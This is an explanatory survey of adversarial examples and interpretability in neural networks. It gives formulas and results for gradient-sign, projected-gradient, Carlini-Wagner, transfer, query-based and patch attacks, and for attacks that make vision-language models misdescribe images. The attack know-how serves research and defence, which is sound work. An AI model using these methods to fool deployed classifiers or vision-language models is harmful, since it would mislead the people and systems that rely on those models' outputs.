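# Fragility and inscrutability of supervised neural networks

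## How a supervised network is trained and tested

A supervised neural network is a program that assigns inputs to categories using a rule fitted to labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with the object they show, or past loan applications labelled with whether the applicant repaid. Such networks score well on standard tests, but they are fragile and inscrutable. Fragility means that a network that classifies almost every test image correctly can give a confident wrong answer after someone changes the image by an amount too small for a person to notice. Researchers call an input deliberately altered in this way an adversarial example. Inscrutability means that even engineers who can read every number inside a network find it hard to say why it gave a particular answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported evidence of both weaknesses.

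### Layers, loss and two gradients

The input to a network is a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, is 28 by 28 pixels, so it becomes 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. A colour photograph has three values per pixel. A loan application might become an income, a date of birth and a code for the home address.

The network passes this list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and replaces every negative result with zero, which gives max(0, Wx + b). The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, one for each of its units, and they form the input to the next layer. The last layer produces one score z for each class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

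pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

For this reason, *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) notes that people can read the outputs as probabilities. This reading is a convention, and the formula does not guarantee that a network is right 99 times in 100 when its output is 0.99.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For classification, the usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and about 4.6 at p = 0.01, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) points out that the rest of the procedure is the same as for much simpler statistical models, which also use the gradient of the loss to reduce it. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. An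 algorithm called backpropagation computes it, working from the last layer to the first. The training program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch of examples.

Engineers choose the layers, the loss and the data, but not the weights. One layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 9,216 × 4,096 weights, about 38 million. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, attributes the opacity of such systems partly to engineers' lack of influence over these values. He adds that knowing all the values would not explain the network, because what it has learned often does not map neatly onto single weights.

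The loss has a gradient with respect to the input as well as the weights, because the operations in a standard network are differentiable almost everywhere in both, as *Deep Neural Networks* (2017) observes. In a one-layer network with two classes, for example, the score for the correct class is w·x, the sum of each input value times its weight. The loss is −log p, where p = 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)). Its gradient is −(1 − p)x with respect to the weights and −(1 − p)w with respect to the input. Training lowers the loss by holding x fixed and moving w against its gradient, whereas holding w fixed and moving x along its gradient raises the loss. A small change δ to the input changes the loss by roughly the sum of each value in δ times the matching value in the input gradient. Attackers use the input gradient to find harmful changes, and several explanation methods use it to score pixels.

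### What a test score measures

A network could memorise its training examples, so developers measure its accuracy on labelled data kept out of training. If the test inputs are independent draws from the same source as the training data, the share it classifies correctly estimates how often it will be right on further draws. With 10,000 test images and 98% accuracy, the standard error of this estimate is only about 0.14 percentage points.

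The test score is an average over typical inputs. Every test image has many variants that a person could not tell from it, and the test checks only the image itself. If each of the 784 pixels of a digit can either stay as it is or move one brightness step, out of 255, in a single direction, there are already 2⁷⁸⁴ variants, a number with 237 digits. A network that is right on nearly all of them and wrong on a few can have the same test score as a network with no such errors, but an attacker needs only one error.

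The score also depends on the source of the data staying the same. Zednik retells a famous and probably apocryphal story of a network meant to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks. All the photographs of friendly tanks were taken in sunny weather and all the photographs of enemy tanks in cloudy weather, so the network learned to distinguish the weather instead of the tanks. It would have scored very well on test photographs from the same two occasions. The weather is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the network is meant to detect. The error would appear only under distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the network is used on.

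### Measuring a small change

To study the worst nearby input, researchers must define "nearby". They usually measure the change δ with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one input value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed under the chosen norm.

Digital images usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1 an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. An image in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values, and changing them all by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is tighter on average, at a little over two steps per value when spread evenly, but it also lets a single value change by half the range.

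*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses budgets of 8/255 and 0.5 for its public ranking of CIFAR models, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. These budgets are small enough that the correct label should stay the same. The paper describes resistance to changes within these budgets as necessary but not sufficient. For instance, slightly rotating a photograph can change many pixel values by far more than the budget, while a person still sees the same object.

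Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is ideally the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget, but computing this exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers instead publish the share still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget. This is an upper bound, since a better attack may break more inputs. A weak attack therefore makes a network look safer than it is, so Croce and colleagues run four attacks in sequence, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break.

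The gap between the two accuracies is large even for networks built to resist attack. On Croce and colleagues' list from March 2021, the best CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.56% at a budget of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 82–94% clean and 27–64% robust accuracy for the resistant models it compares at the same budget. Its highest robust accuracy is below the 2021 record, so its range does not include the best result achieved.

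### What "why" can mean

When a bank's network rejects a loan application and the applicant asks why, the question can mean at least three things.

It can mean: which inputs mattered? An answer might be that income counted heavily and the spelling of the surname hardly at all.

It can also mean "what did the network compute from those inputs?", which a list of important inputs doesn't answer. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog. One marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which region mattered, but not how the network got from that region to either label.

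It can also mean "Are those good reasons?", which a complete description of the computation would not settle. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes models that people cannot understand on inspection from models that people can understand but that rest on statistical relationships that defy intuition. Suppose the bank's rule is clear and gives weight to the applicant's place of birth. Whether the bank may or should lend on that basis is a question about law and fairness. Conversely, a justification, as *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines it, gives grounds for thinking a decision good without necessarily describing how it was reached.

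### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the computation that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They argue that human judges cannot test faithfulness, because anyone who understood the network well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that checking whether people make better decisions with explanations than without does not test faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the classifier when punctuation was highlighted and would make better decisions, but the highlights would not reflect how the classifier worked.

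A model can reproduce another model's outputs without correctly explaining them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she describes, so a second model that uses race could imitate the predictions quite well. But its explanation of a high prediction, that the person is black, would be false of the original model, which does not use race.

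Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, and there is no single scale for it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of the three established measures it examines can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of the three, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, apply to explanations that pick out a few words as important. Sufficiency is the drop in the network's score when only those words remain, and a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those words are deleted, and a large drop is good.

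Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favor different explanations, as an invented example shows. A network scores the review "superb, never dull" at 0.95 for "positive". Suppose "superb" alone also scores 0.95 and "never dull" scores 0.80, while "never" alone scores 0.40 and "superb, dull" scores 0.60. By sufficiency, "superb" is the better explanation, because keeping only that word lowers the score by 0, compared with 0.55 for "never". By comprehensiveness, "never" is better, because removing it lowers the score by 0.35, compared with 0.15 for "superb". Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle which test to use, and that the choice has to depend on the purpose of the explanation. A claim that a method is faithful therefore means little unless its author names the test.

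### The paper that reported both weaknesses

Szegedy and colleagues first examined what single units represent. Earlier researchers had found that the images that activated a unit most strongly had something in common, and concluded that the unit represented that shared feature. Szegedy and colleagues repeated this with MNIST digits and found units that responded to, for example, a round stroke at the bottom. Then they replaced the single unit with a random weighted combination of all the units in the layer. The images that gave the highest values for these combinations had just as much in common, such as a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave the same result on photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning resides in the space of activations as a whole, not in individual units.

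They judged this by eye, from rows of images, and a later measurement went against the strong form of the claim. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted how many distinct visual concepts matched at least one of the 256 units in a late layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They found matches by comparing the area where a unit was highly active with areas that people had labelled. After a random rotation, which mixes all the units together, the count fell by 80%, although the rotated layer held the same information for classification. In that layer, at least, single units were far more meaningful than random combinations. The weaker claim, that a unit need not have one readable meaning, has held up better, because a layer can represent features along directions that match no single unit.

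The second finding concerned small changes to the input. For an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the change r with the smallest ℓ2 norm that made the network output l while all pixel values stayed between 0 and 1. Finding the exact smallest change is intractable, so they minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l) with a standard optimisation routine and searched for a suitable value of c. The first term penalises large changes, and the second penalises outputs other than l.

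The researchers found small changes that caused misclassification for every sample they tried, in every network. AlexNet classified a row of altered photographs as ostriches, including some it had labelled correctly before they were altered. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. If this is the root-mean-square change per value, the measure used for digits, it is less than two of the 255 brightness steps. On the MNIST digits, average distortions between 0.058 and 0.14 reduced the accuracy of six models on the training images to zero. The model that needed the smallest distortion, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, had a test error of 1.64%. Random noise was far less harmful. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

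The altered images also fooled other networks. Among the six models, adversarial examples made for one model caused error rates of 2% to 87% in another. To find out whether a shared training set was responsible, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three networks. Networks A and B had different layer sizes but learned from the same half. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the other half. The table compares error rates on test images altered to fool A with error rates on test images altered by random noise of about the same size.

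| Change to the test images | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A (average 0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Same change enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the smallest size, transfer to network C was slight, at 5.9% compared with 2.4% for noise. At size 0.1, it was 43% compared with 2.7% for noise, which is hard to explain by quirks of one network or one sample of digits.

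The authors then had to explain how such errors could occur when the test error was about 2%. They suggested that adversarial examples are so rare among all possible inputs that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test image. Rational numbers are similar, since there is one near every point on a line, although a randomly chosen point is almost never rational. They offered this as a possible explanation and said that they did not know how often such inputs occur. In their noise experiments, random changes of the same size hardly ever caused an error, which is consistent with adversarial examples being rare.

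## How to find a small change that alters the output

Szegedy and colleagues' search for adversarial examples was slow because it solved a separate optimisation problem for every image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the search with a formula that needs only one gradient. Many later attacks repeat this step, and others estimate the gradient when the attacker has no access to the network's weights.

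### One gradient, one step

Suppose an attacker has an image x with n input values and an ℓ∞ budget ε. Let g be the input gradient. A small change δ then raises the loss by roughly

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the largest possible sum while every δᵢ stays between −ε and ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, changing one value leaves the allowance for the others untouched, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. The best choice is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. This gives

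δ = ε · sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It uses only the sign of each gᵢ, so a pixel that slightly affects the loss changes by as much as one that strongly affects it. An ℓ2 budget instead limits the combined size of the changes across all pixels, and the best change is proportional to g.

A linear classifier illustrates how much a small change to the input can alter the output. Suppose its 10,000 inputs are the brightness values of a 100-by-100 greyscale image, and each weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. It computes a score and converts it into a probability of "cat", 1/(1 + exp(−score)). A photograph of a dog scores −1.5, so the probability of "cat" is 0.18 and the classifier correctly answers "dog".

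The input gradient of a linear classifier is a multiple of its weights, and here, where a higher score means a higher loss, it has the same signs as the weights. With ε = 4/255, or about 0.0157, the attacker adds 0.0157 to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts 0.0157 from every pixel with a negative weight. Each pixel then raises the score by 0.0157 × 0.02, about 0.000314, and 10,000 pixels raise it by 3.14. The new score is 1.64 and the probability of "cat" is 0.84, although no pixel has moved by more than four brightness steps. (The sum assumes that no pixel was already so dark or bright that the change would take it out of range.)

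If the attacker chooses the signs by tossing a coin, most of the 10,000 contributions cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.000314 × √10,000, or about 0.03, so a typical draw leaves the probability between 0.178 and 0.187. The aimed change shifts the sum a hundred times as far, and would close the gap of 1.5 even with a budget of two brightness steps. Random changes would need a budget of three quarters of the brightness range for one standard deviation to close the same gap.

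For a linear classifier, the formula gives the most damaging change exactly. For a deep network it is an approximation, since the gradient describes the loss only near x, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that it often worked anyway. In their best-known example, they changed each value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest brightness step of an ordinary digital image. This changed the output of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier.

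They measured error rates on simpler images, with larger changes. On MNIST digits with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. (A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums.) A softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A change of this size is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or background. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at ε = 0.1, with inputs rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

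### Repeating the step

In a deep network the gradient can change direction within the budget, so a single large step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Choose a random starting point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move every input value by a small step in the direction of its sign.
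3. If a value is now more than ε from its original, set it back to the limit. Also keep it between 0 and 1. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often between 10 and 100 times. Then restart from another random point, and keep the result with the highest loss.

An invented network with two inputs shows what the repetition gains. Let a and b be the changes to the two inputs as fractions of the budget, so that each lies between −1 and 1. The attack succeeds if this score becomes positive:

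−2.5 + 3a + b − 2 · max(0, a + b − 1)

At the clean input, where a and b are 0, the last term is zero and the score rises with both a and b. The fast gradient sign method therefore sets both to 1. This activates the last term, and the score reaches only −0.5. Projected gradient descent starts from the clean input, takes steps of a quarter of the budget, and reaches a = b = 0.75 after three steps. There the score falls as b rises, so the next three steps take a to its limit of 1 and bring b back to 0. The score is then 0.5, and the attack has succeeded.

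Aleksander Madry and colleagues argued in 2017 that projected gradient descent with random restarts is close to the strongest attack possible using only gradients. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), this argument made projected gradient descent the reference attack for ℓ∞ budgets. Like the fast gradient sign method, it requires white-box access, meaning the attacker must have the architecture and the weights, because it backpropagates through every layer.

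### The smallest change that succeeds

Projected gradient descent looks for an error within a fixed budget. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, also from 2017 and also white-box, looks for the nearest error instead. For a wrong class t chosen by the attacker, the ℓ2 version minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(0, highest score of any other class − score of t)

Szegedy and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss as the penalty, but Carlini and Wagner used the gap between the scores before softmax. This penalty is zero once t has the highest score, so the optimiser then only has to shrink δ. The gap also provides a usable gradient when a network is extremely confident. By contrast, the gradient of the cross-entropy for the correct class contains the factor 1 − p, which can be so small that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, leaving the attacker no direction to follow.

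The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making it alter the output. If c is too small, the optimisation produces a tiny change that fails, and if c is too large, the change succeeds but is bigger than necessary. The attacker uses binary search to find a suitable c, running the optimisation for each value tried. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, the attacker writes it as (tanh(u) + 1)/2, which stays in that range for every u, and optimises u.

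For the linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, the smallest ℓ2 change that brings the score to zero is the score, 1.5, divided by the length of the weight vector, 2. This gives 0.75, or 0.0075 per pixel, which is slightly less than two brightness steps. A deep network has no such formula, so finding each distance takes many gradient computations.

### Attacks without the weights

If a company offers its classifier only through a website, an attacker cannot see the weights. The attacker can instead compute the change on a substitute, such as a public network for the same task or one trained on labels collected from the company's classifier, and then submit the altered image to the original. This often works, apparently because networks trained on similar data rely on similar patterns.

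Whether a change computed on a substitute network also fools the target depends strongly on the two networks. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), images computed on the classifier DenseNet-121, with changes of up to 16 brightness steps, reduced the accuracy of its larger relative DenseNet-201 from 74.80% to 8.45%. The same substitute reduced the accuracy of ViT-B/16, a transformer with a very different architecture, only from 83.80% to 53.05%. A small transformer was a better substitute for ViT-B/16 and reduced its accuracy to 33.90%. None of these targets had any defence.

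If the target returns probabilities, an attacker can also estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and observing whether the probability of the correct class falls. In the linear example, raising one pixel by one brightness step changes the probability by about 0.00001. An attacker who receives probabilities to six decimal places could find the sign of every weight with about 10,000 queries. To save queries, attackers usually change all pixels at once in random patterns and average the patterns, giving more weight to those that lowered the probability of the correct class.

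If the target returns only its final answer, most small changes have no visible effect. A common solution is to start from an image that the target already misclassifies and move it towards the original in small steps, keeping only the steps after which the answer is still wrong. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a different method on models that give text answers to questions about images. They divided each image into 49 tiles and blanked them one at a time to see which altered the answer most. They then replaced the most sensitive tiles (up to four) with noise, and adjusted the noise according to how the text changed.

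Ai and colleagues compared attacks with different levels of access to the model. Projected gradient descent, a white-box attack, had a success rate of 0.91 with 10 queries. A method that estimates gradients from scores reached 0.72 with more than 1,000 queries, and their own text-only method reached 0.81 with 150. The figure of 150 queries is hard to reconcile with their settings, which call for 200 trial changes per update, so a single update would exceed it. The comparison still supports the expectation that white-box attacks succeed most often and need the fewest queries.

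### Printed patches

The attacks with a small ε all assume that the attacker can edit the image file. Someone who can only place an object in front of a camera cannot control individual pixels, because distance, angle and lighting alter them all. A patch attack therefore allows any change, but only within a small area. It limits the size of that area instead of ε, and the patch is usually easy to see.

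To make a patch, the attacker pastes a trial version into many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, then computes the average loss over these photographs and adjusts the patch's pixels along the gradient. After many rounds the patch works in most positions, and the attacker prints it. The attacker needs the target network's gradients or a substitute network to make the patch, but only needs access to the scene, such as a road sign, to use it.

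A patch that has to work on every image is weaker than one made for a single image. When Ai and colleagues required the same noise tiles to work on every image, the attack needed more queries and ended with lower scores, because the sensitive regions differ between images. They tested only digital images, so their results do not measure how much effectiveness a patch loses when it is printed and photographed.

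### Why AutoAttack became the standard test

A poor choice of step size, number of steps or number of restarts weakens a projected gradient descent attack, and researchers who propose a defence usually attack it themselves. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks that runs with fixed settings and is used for the RobustBench ranking.

Two of the four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size, reducing it when the loss stops improving. One raises the cross-entropy. The other aims at specific wrong classes and uses a ratio of score differences. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish without changing any answer, but it does not change this ratio. The third attack searches for the nearest point at which the answer changes, as Carlini and Wagner's does. The fourth,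 Square Attack, changes random square regions and keeps each change that makes the output scores worse. It uses no gradients, so it can still succeed when a defence has made the gradients useless without removing the errors.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 defences that used no randomness. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* reports that AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than originally published for all but one of them. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 defences and 30 points for eight. These results were a strong reason to test defences with a common attack, and *VanillaBench* describes AutoAttack as widely accepted.

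AutoAttack is slightly stronger than a long run of projected gradient descent. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports both results for four ImageNet networks trained to resist attack, measured on the same 1,000 images at a budget of 4/255. A ResNet-101 classified 46.5% of the images correctly after 100 steps of projected gradient descent, compared with 42.2% after AutoAttack. For Swin-L, the most resistant of the four, the figures were 63.9% and 62.3%. But because AutoAttack's settings are fixed, a defence that happens to disrupt all four of its attacks can still fail against an attack designed for that defence.

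### Undefended networks in 2025 and 2026

Networks trained without a defence remain almost completely vulnerable to white-box attacks. CLIP, a widely used network, classifies a photograph by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP with AutoAttack at 4/255, and its accuracy on Caltech256, a set of object photographs, fell to 0%.

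*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) gives AutoAttack results for CLIP on 15 datasets. CLIP's average accuracy under attack was 2.69%, and it was 0.00% on ten of the datasets, including ImageNet. Another of the ten, PCAM, contains tissue images with only two possible labels, so random guessing would score about 50%. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% by changing CLIP's answer on every PCAM image it had originally labeled correctly.

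Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary text, often use CLIP or a similar network to process the image. The attacker can use the same kind of loss as for a classifier, added up over the words of the answer:

loss = −Σ log P(next word | image, question, earlier words)

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, distinguish untargeted attacks, which raise the loss of the correct answer so that the model gives a different one, from targeted attacks, which lower the loss of a sentence chosen by the attacker. They report near-zero performance for undefended models under attack. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), which tested perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, likewise calls LLaVA-1.5-7B with the original CLIP "completely vulnerable"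 to untargeted attacks.

Making a model describe a particular false scene is harder. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) did this with Qwen3-VL and the older Qwen2.5-VL, whose weights are public. These models divide an image into small regions and convert each region into a list of numbers, called a visual token, for the language part to process. Zhang and colleagues changed the pixels of a source image, such as one of a dog, until each of its visual tokens resembled the token at the same position in a target image, such as one of a cat.

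They then asked the model separate questions about the altered image. They counted a replacement as complete only if, according to the model's answers, the target was the main object, the target was present, and the source was absent. The table gives the results for 469 pairs of photographs.

| Budget | Qwen2.5-VL, complete replacement | Qwen3-VL, complete replacement | Qwen3-VL, target said to be present |
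|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 6.8% | 8.7% | 35.0% |
| 4/255 | 33.0% | 38.2% | 80.6% |
| 8/255 | 66.1% | 64.4% | 98.3% |

The last column shows that many of the failures were partial successes. At 4/255 the model's output usually included the target, but it often still included the source or gave the wrong main object. Descriptions could also mix the two images. For one altered photograph of a dog, the model described a tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps where the dog was.

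For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on the model's text output, optimizing the change so that the model would name the target. The rate of complete replacement stayed at around 24% as the budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, because the loss had no term for removing the source. On video, matching the tokens completely replaced the source in 35.9% of 128 pairs at a budget of only 1/255. The videos came from a different dataset than the photographs, which may explain part of the difference in results.

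The success rates depend on a single language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored all the answers without a check against human judgement. The test conditions also favoured the attack, which used the target's own weights and delivered the altered pixels to the model without compression or rescaling. Zhang and colleagues note that attacks through a substitute network usually use budgets of 8/255 to 16/255. Malik and colleagues found that random transformations of the image restored much of an undefended model's performance when the attacker did not know about them. The rates in the table are therefore better evidence of what the models can misperceive than of how often an outsider could fool a deployed product.

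### Does more training data help?

In the broadest recent study of this question, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They changed colours, laid geometric patterns over the photographs, pasted in other objects, and added corruptions such as those in the ImageNet-C test set. They also used artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. None of these changes was limited to a small size, and none used the models' gradients.

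The share of correctly classified images that a model misclassified after a change fell by 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training data, but models trained on more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the share fell by only 0.46 points with each tenfold increase in data and by 12.5 points with each tenfold increase in model size. Increasing the data from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the whole range, would lower the share by an estimated 2 points or so if model size stayed the same.

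The choice of images seems to have mattered too. The largest version of DINOv2, trained on 142 million selected images, had the lowest error rate, 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web came close. The models also differed in architecture and training method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of selection.

Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work, so we can't assume their trend holds for small, aimed changes. CLIP is a more direct test of those. OpenAI trained the original version on 400 million images, compared with 1.2 million in the standard ImageNet training set, yet standard CLIP still falls to 0% accuracy in Nie and colleagues' test at 4/255.

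## Why such small changes are enough

Researchers can reliably find adversarial examples but disagree about why networks are so sensitive to them. The main explanations are the near-linear behaviour of networks, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the training procedure, and the data.

### Many small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Suppose a linear classifier has n weights with an average absolute value of m. An attacker who changes every input value by ε in the harmful direction moves the score by εmn. If the signs of the changes are random, the typical effect grows only with √n. When the weights are similar in size, the attacker's change therefore moves the score about √n times as far as a random one. This explains the factor of 100 in the example with 10,000 inputs, and the factor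 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is about 388. Although deep networks are not linear overall, engineers prefer layers that are linear over wide ranges because such layers are easier to train.

If this explanation is right, adversarial examples should fill broad regions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by moving an image of a digit steadily along the sign of its gradient. The network's scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This result counts against the suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are isolated points scattered everywhere, like the rational numbers.

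Truly linear models are also vulnerable, as expected. A logistic regression that separated 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% after a change of ε = 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a highly nonlinear network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in these wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the maxout network.

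Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption of local linearity directly. A network built from units of the form max(0, Wx + b) is exactly linear until some unit switches on or off. They computed every such switch along the straight line from a test image to its adversarial version. They found many, where a locally linear network would have none, and usually more than along a random direction. On one of their two image sets, the median ratio of adversarial to random switches was 1.36. The gradient along the line also differed from the gradient at the starting image by more than 250% on average.

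The same researchers found that networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear pieces along such lines. If too much linearity caused the weakness, one would expect these networks to have more pieces. The results refute the strict claim that an image and its adversarial version lie on one linear piece, but not the argument that many small effects add up, since an attack succeeds if the loss rises enough along the way, even unevenly.

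However, this arithmetic is incomplete, because a large number of inputs is not enough to make a classifier fragile. Suppose someone doubles the width and height of a photograph by replacing each pixel with four copies, and copies the weights in the same way. The attacker's total effect becomes four times as large, but so does the clean score, so the attacker needs the same ε as before. For the classifier to be fragile, its weights must also match the image poorly, so that most contributions to the clean score cancel while the attacker's contributions all add up. The linear explanation does not account for why training would produce such weights.

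### Most points lie near an error

In 2018, several groups of mathematicians and computer scientists offered a second explanation, which does not depend on the weights. They argued that in a space with many dimensions, any classifier that makes a few errors must have an error close to most inputs.

One theorem of this kind assumes that images follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of these images, at least half of all images lie within an ℓ2 distance of 2.33σ of an error. This is because, among all regions containing 1% of the images, one with a flat boundary has the fewest images within any given distance. Such a boundary lies 2.33σ from the mean, so the half of the images on the same side of the mean as the errors are within 2.33σ of an error.

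The distance from an image to the nearest error does not depend on n, the number of values per image, whereas the typical distance from an image to the average image grows with √n. With 3,072 values per image, as in CIFAR-10, and σ = 0.25, an image lies about 14 from the average image, but half of all images lie within 0.58 of an error. That is close to the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 on adversarial changes.

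Real images do not meet the assumption, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 90% of the variance lies in 98 of 3,072 directions for CIFAR-10 and 86 of 784 for MNIST. If 90% of the variance in the example above were spread evenly over 98 directions, the standard deviation along each would be about 1.3, and the guaranteed distance would rise from 0.58 to about 3. The theorem would then permit a classifier that resists every change within the usual budget.

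Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a theorem ruling out robustness cannot fully explain why ordinary classifiers lack it, because researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image sets.

### Why random noise misses the weakness

Geometry is more successful at explaining why noise rarely causes errors in a network that an attacker can fool easily. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, consider an image at a distance a from a flat boundary between two classes. They draw random changes evenly from a ball of radius r around the image, where r is at least a. The probability that one such change crosses the boundary is at most

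½ · (1 − a²/r²)^(n/2)

The bound shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions because a random change is almost perpendicular to any particular direction. Only a tiny part of its length points towards the boundary. For n = 3,072 and noise ten times as long as the shortest harmful change, the bound is about 1 in 10 million.

Sutton and colleagues then measured this on real networks, training a separate one for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. A gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. To each of those images they applied 2,000 random changes at each of several sizes. The table shows the share of these images that were misclassified at least once (the median over class pairs) and the upper limit that the theorem gives for a flat boundary.

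| Largest noise, relative to the smallest adversarial change found | Limit for a flat boundary, 2,000 tries | Images that failed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | practically 0% | 0.17% |
| 5 times | practically 0% | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 0.02% | 40.57% |

The measured rates are low for small noise, as the theorem suggests, but they are well above its limit. Either real boundaries curve towards the image or the attack missed the shortest harmful change. A missed shorter change could explain much of the gap at the largest size. If the true distance were half the distance found, the limit for a single try would rise from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 100. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, which have 150,528 values, noise ten times as long as the adversarial change caused an error on only 2.5% of the vulnerable images for one network and 1.4% for another.

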